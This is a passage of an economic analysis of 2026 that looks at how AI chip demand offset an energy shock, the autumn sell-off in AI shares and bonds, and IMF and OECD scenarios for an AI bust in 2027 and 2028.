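The slowdown also hit Gulf economies hard, whereas an AI bust would have hit the United States and Asia's chip exporters hardest. The IMF expected Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3 percent in 2026, and those of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar by more than 10 percent. Growth in emerging and developing economies slowed from 4.5 to 3.7 percent, while growth in advanced economies rose from 2.0 to 2.1 percent, according to AP's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026).

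### How AI demand offset the energy shock

Those exporters did very well. South Korea imports nearly all its oil, which left it exposed to the closure, but its exports in September were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier. The OECD expected its economy to grow by 3.8 percent in 2026 because of world demand for chips. The OECD forecast only 1 percent for the euro area, which also imports most of its energy but sells much less AI equipment, as 中财网's *AI投资强劲支撑 OECD上调2026全球增长预测* (2026) reported.

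The US economy also held up. In October the IMF forecast that it would grow 2.3 percent in 2026, supported by consumption, government budgets and technology investment, according to Xinhua. By December the OECD expected 2.5 percent. Both are a little above 2025's 2.1 percent.

The concentration of growth in 32 economies supports the same conclusion. The IMF found that the strongest performers had little exposure to the energy shock and close ties to AI hardware. In October, it cut its forecasts for almost half of all economies even though it raised its forecast for the world.

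It is harder to say how many tenths of a point AI added to growth. The IMF's January baseline already included a good deal of AI investment, though the IMF expected the boom to lose momentum during the year. Spending kept growing instead, so it was stronger in 2026 than the IMF had expected.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns demand for AI equipment rather than what businesses gain from using AI. The OECD found that fewer than 10 percent of people used AI every day at work, and that most firms with AI had not reorganised around it. The evidence from 2026 shows that companies could support world growth for another year by spending in expectation of productivity gains, but it is still unclear whether those gains will come.

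### Falls in AI shares and bonds

AI shares fell several times before October and recovered quickly each time. In mid-September, for example, investors sold shares after leading AI executives warned about the technology's risks. The Nasdaq still ended that week 0.7 percent higher and closed at a record on 21 September, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026).

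The autumn decline was much larger. It began after 6 October, when the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 and the Nasdaq at a record 27,599.79, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). The table compares later closing prices with that day's.

| Close | S&P 500 | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 5.9% lower | 11.9% lower |
| 20 November | 11.6% lower | 17.9% lower |
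| 27 November | 6.7% lower | 12.6% lower |
| 1 December | 5.3% lower | 10.1% lower |
| 4 December | 6.7% lower | 12.4% lower |

The trouble started with chip shares and the bonds of companies that rent out data centres. By 14 October the main index of semiconductor shares had fallen for six sessions in a row and was down 7.5 percent for the month. That day, CoreWeave's shares lost about 15.5 percent and the yield on its bonds rose above 15 percent, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026). South Korea's main share index had dropped 5.5 percent the day before.

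CoreWeave had around $50 billion of debt and was losing money. By 15 October, insuring that debt against default cost about 10 percent a year, which implied a nearly 63 percent chance of default within five years, up from about 30 percent a year earlier, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). Such figures usually overstate the real chance because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk, so the doubling in a year is more informative than the level.

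On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq 5.5 percent. Voters in ten states had considered local measures on data centres and backed restrictions in nearly all of them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that AMD, which designs AI chips, lost 17.3 percent in a day.

The Nasdaq fell 10 percent in the week ending 20 November, its largest weekly loss since March 2020, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November in the biggest offering ever, and they fell 8.5 percent in their first full day of trading. Nvidia's shares were 47.5 percent below their 6 October price, a loss of more than $2.5 trillion, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

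The S&P 500 gained 5.6 percent the following week, its best week since April 2025, according to AP's *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026). On 4 December AI shares fell again, and Nvidia lost another 7.8 percent. At that day's close the S&P 500 had recovered a little over two-fifths of its autumn loss and the Nasdaq about a third. The S&P 500 was still up roughly 6 percent for the year.

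Doubts about AI explain only part of the fall. Interest rates were rising, voters had turned against data centres, and Nvidia was in a leadership crisis after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned (the board reinstated him on 23 November). Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, thought investors were judging how companies paid for AI, and that the technology could do well even if many of its backers did not. That seems right for October, when the weakest borrowers suffered most.

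The news on 4 December was closer to what Gourinchas had warned about. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). These figures cover only one company over two months, and customers may have gone to rivals because OpenAI's latest model had received a muted response.

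### Whether the falls reached the wider economy

By early December there was little sign that they had. US employers advertised 7.7 million jobs in October, the most since May 2024. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that a survey of manufacturers showed an 11th straight month of expansion in November. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026), the economic researcher Rebecca Patterson noted that the number of people receiving unemployment benefits had fallen by 9.6 percent during 2026. She considered this better evidence than the monthly jobs figures, which are volatile.

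The main exception was the monthly jobs figure for November, when US employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added. Economists had expected a gain of about 85,000. The details do not look much like an AI bust, though. James Knightley of the bank ING called construction and manufacturing the only real areas of encouragement, and job losses from cancelled data centres should appear early in construction.

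Credit did not tighten for every borrower either. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.02 percent on 4 December, down from about 5.3 percent in early October. On several of the worst days for AI shares, investors bought government bonds for safety, which pushed yields down. That is mildly reassuring, because the IMF had found that bond prices often fell along with shares after 2020. Anthropic's record share sale also shows that a leading AI company could still raise a lot of money in mid-November, although doing so would have been expensive for CoreWeave.

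Some effects may take longer to appear. In a scenario on Econbrowser, share prices fail to recover by the end of the year and US households lose about $3 trillion. If households cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, as Bigot and Espic estimated, they would spend around $80 billion a year less, or about a quarter of a percent of GDP. Most of that drop would come in 2027.

The November fall came so late in the year that it could have only a limited effect on world output in 2026. Even if it had immediately cut output by 1 percent, output for the year would have been only about 0.1 percent lower, because only six weeks remained. An AI correction would have had to start much earlier or be far more severe to lower the year's output by 0.4 percent.

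### What a year without a bust can show

The IMF warned that output would be about 0.4 percent lower if AI disappointed, share prices fell and credit tightened. Only part of that scenario occurred in 2026, and it occurred late in the year, so we can't judge from that year whether the 0.4 percent estimate was right.

A year without an AI bust is only weak evidence about how likely one was. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a bust at 10 percent a year and another puts it at 40 percent. The chance of a year without a bust is 90 percent if the optimist is right and 60 percent if the pessimist is. Someone who thought them equally likely to be right at the start of the year should now put the probability at 60 percent for the optimist and 40 percent for the pessimist. Several years without a bust would be stronger evidence, though the dot-com boom also lasted several years before it collapsed.

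The year is more useful as evidence on the separate links in the IMF's argument. The evidence is strongest for the trade link. If AI orders can lift South Korean exports by 80 percent during an energy crisis, losing those orders would clearly hurt. Asian share markets also fell more than others when AI shares dropped, as the IMF had expected. The autumn gives less support to the idea that trouble in AI quickly spreads to everything else. On 4 December more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, although the index lost 1.5 percent, according to AP's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

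### Why the stakes rose as the forecasts improved

AI can raise a growth forecast while making the expected growth more dependent on AI. In a hypothetical example, forecasters in July expect growth of 3.0 percent, including 0.3 points from AI demand, and in December they expect 3.2 percent, including 0.6 points from AI. Expected growth without AI has fallen from 2.7 to 2.6 percent. The actual October and December revisions were similar in that the IMF and the OECD both named AI investment as a reason for the economy's resilience.

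The economy also had less to fall back on in an AI bust than it had in January, when oil inventories were larger and interest rates were lower. The OECD warned that part of the economy's resilience had come from "buffers that are now wearing thin". Households had been spending their savings, countries had run down their energy inventories, and governments had added to their debts. In December investors saw a roughly 95 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again within days.

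However, part of the correction had already happened. Investors who bought the Nasdaq on 4 December paid 12 percent less than on 6 October, so they would lose less if it fell to any given level. If the Strait of Hormuz reopens in 2027, cheaper oil would soften a slump in AI spending.

Forecasters nevertheless saw more danger in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Ma (2026) reported in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* that the consultancy Capital Economics expected AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, and the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 17 percent below its October peak. The OECD estimated that persistently high energy prices, a further fall in shares and higher risk premiums could together cut world growth in 2027 by about 0.7 percentage points, according to Yicai.

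Ana Galvao of Bloomberg's research arm modelled something closer to a pure AI bust, in which US shares fall 20 percent, credit becomes more expensive and data centre investment pauses. In this scenario, world GDP was 1.3 percent lower in the first year and US growth almost stopped. These losses come early, whereas the IMF's loss figures for its October bust scenario were for 2028. The pause in data centre investment is probably one reason, and that investment was far larger by late 2026 than when Gourinchas spoke in January.
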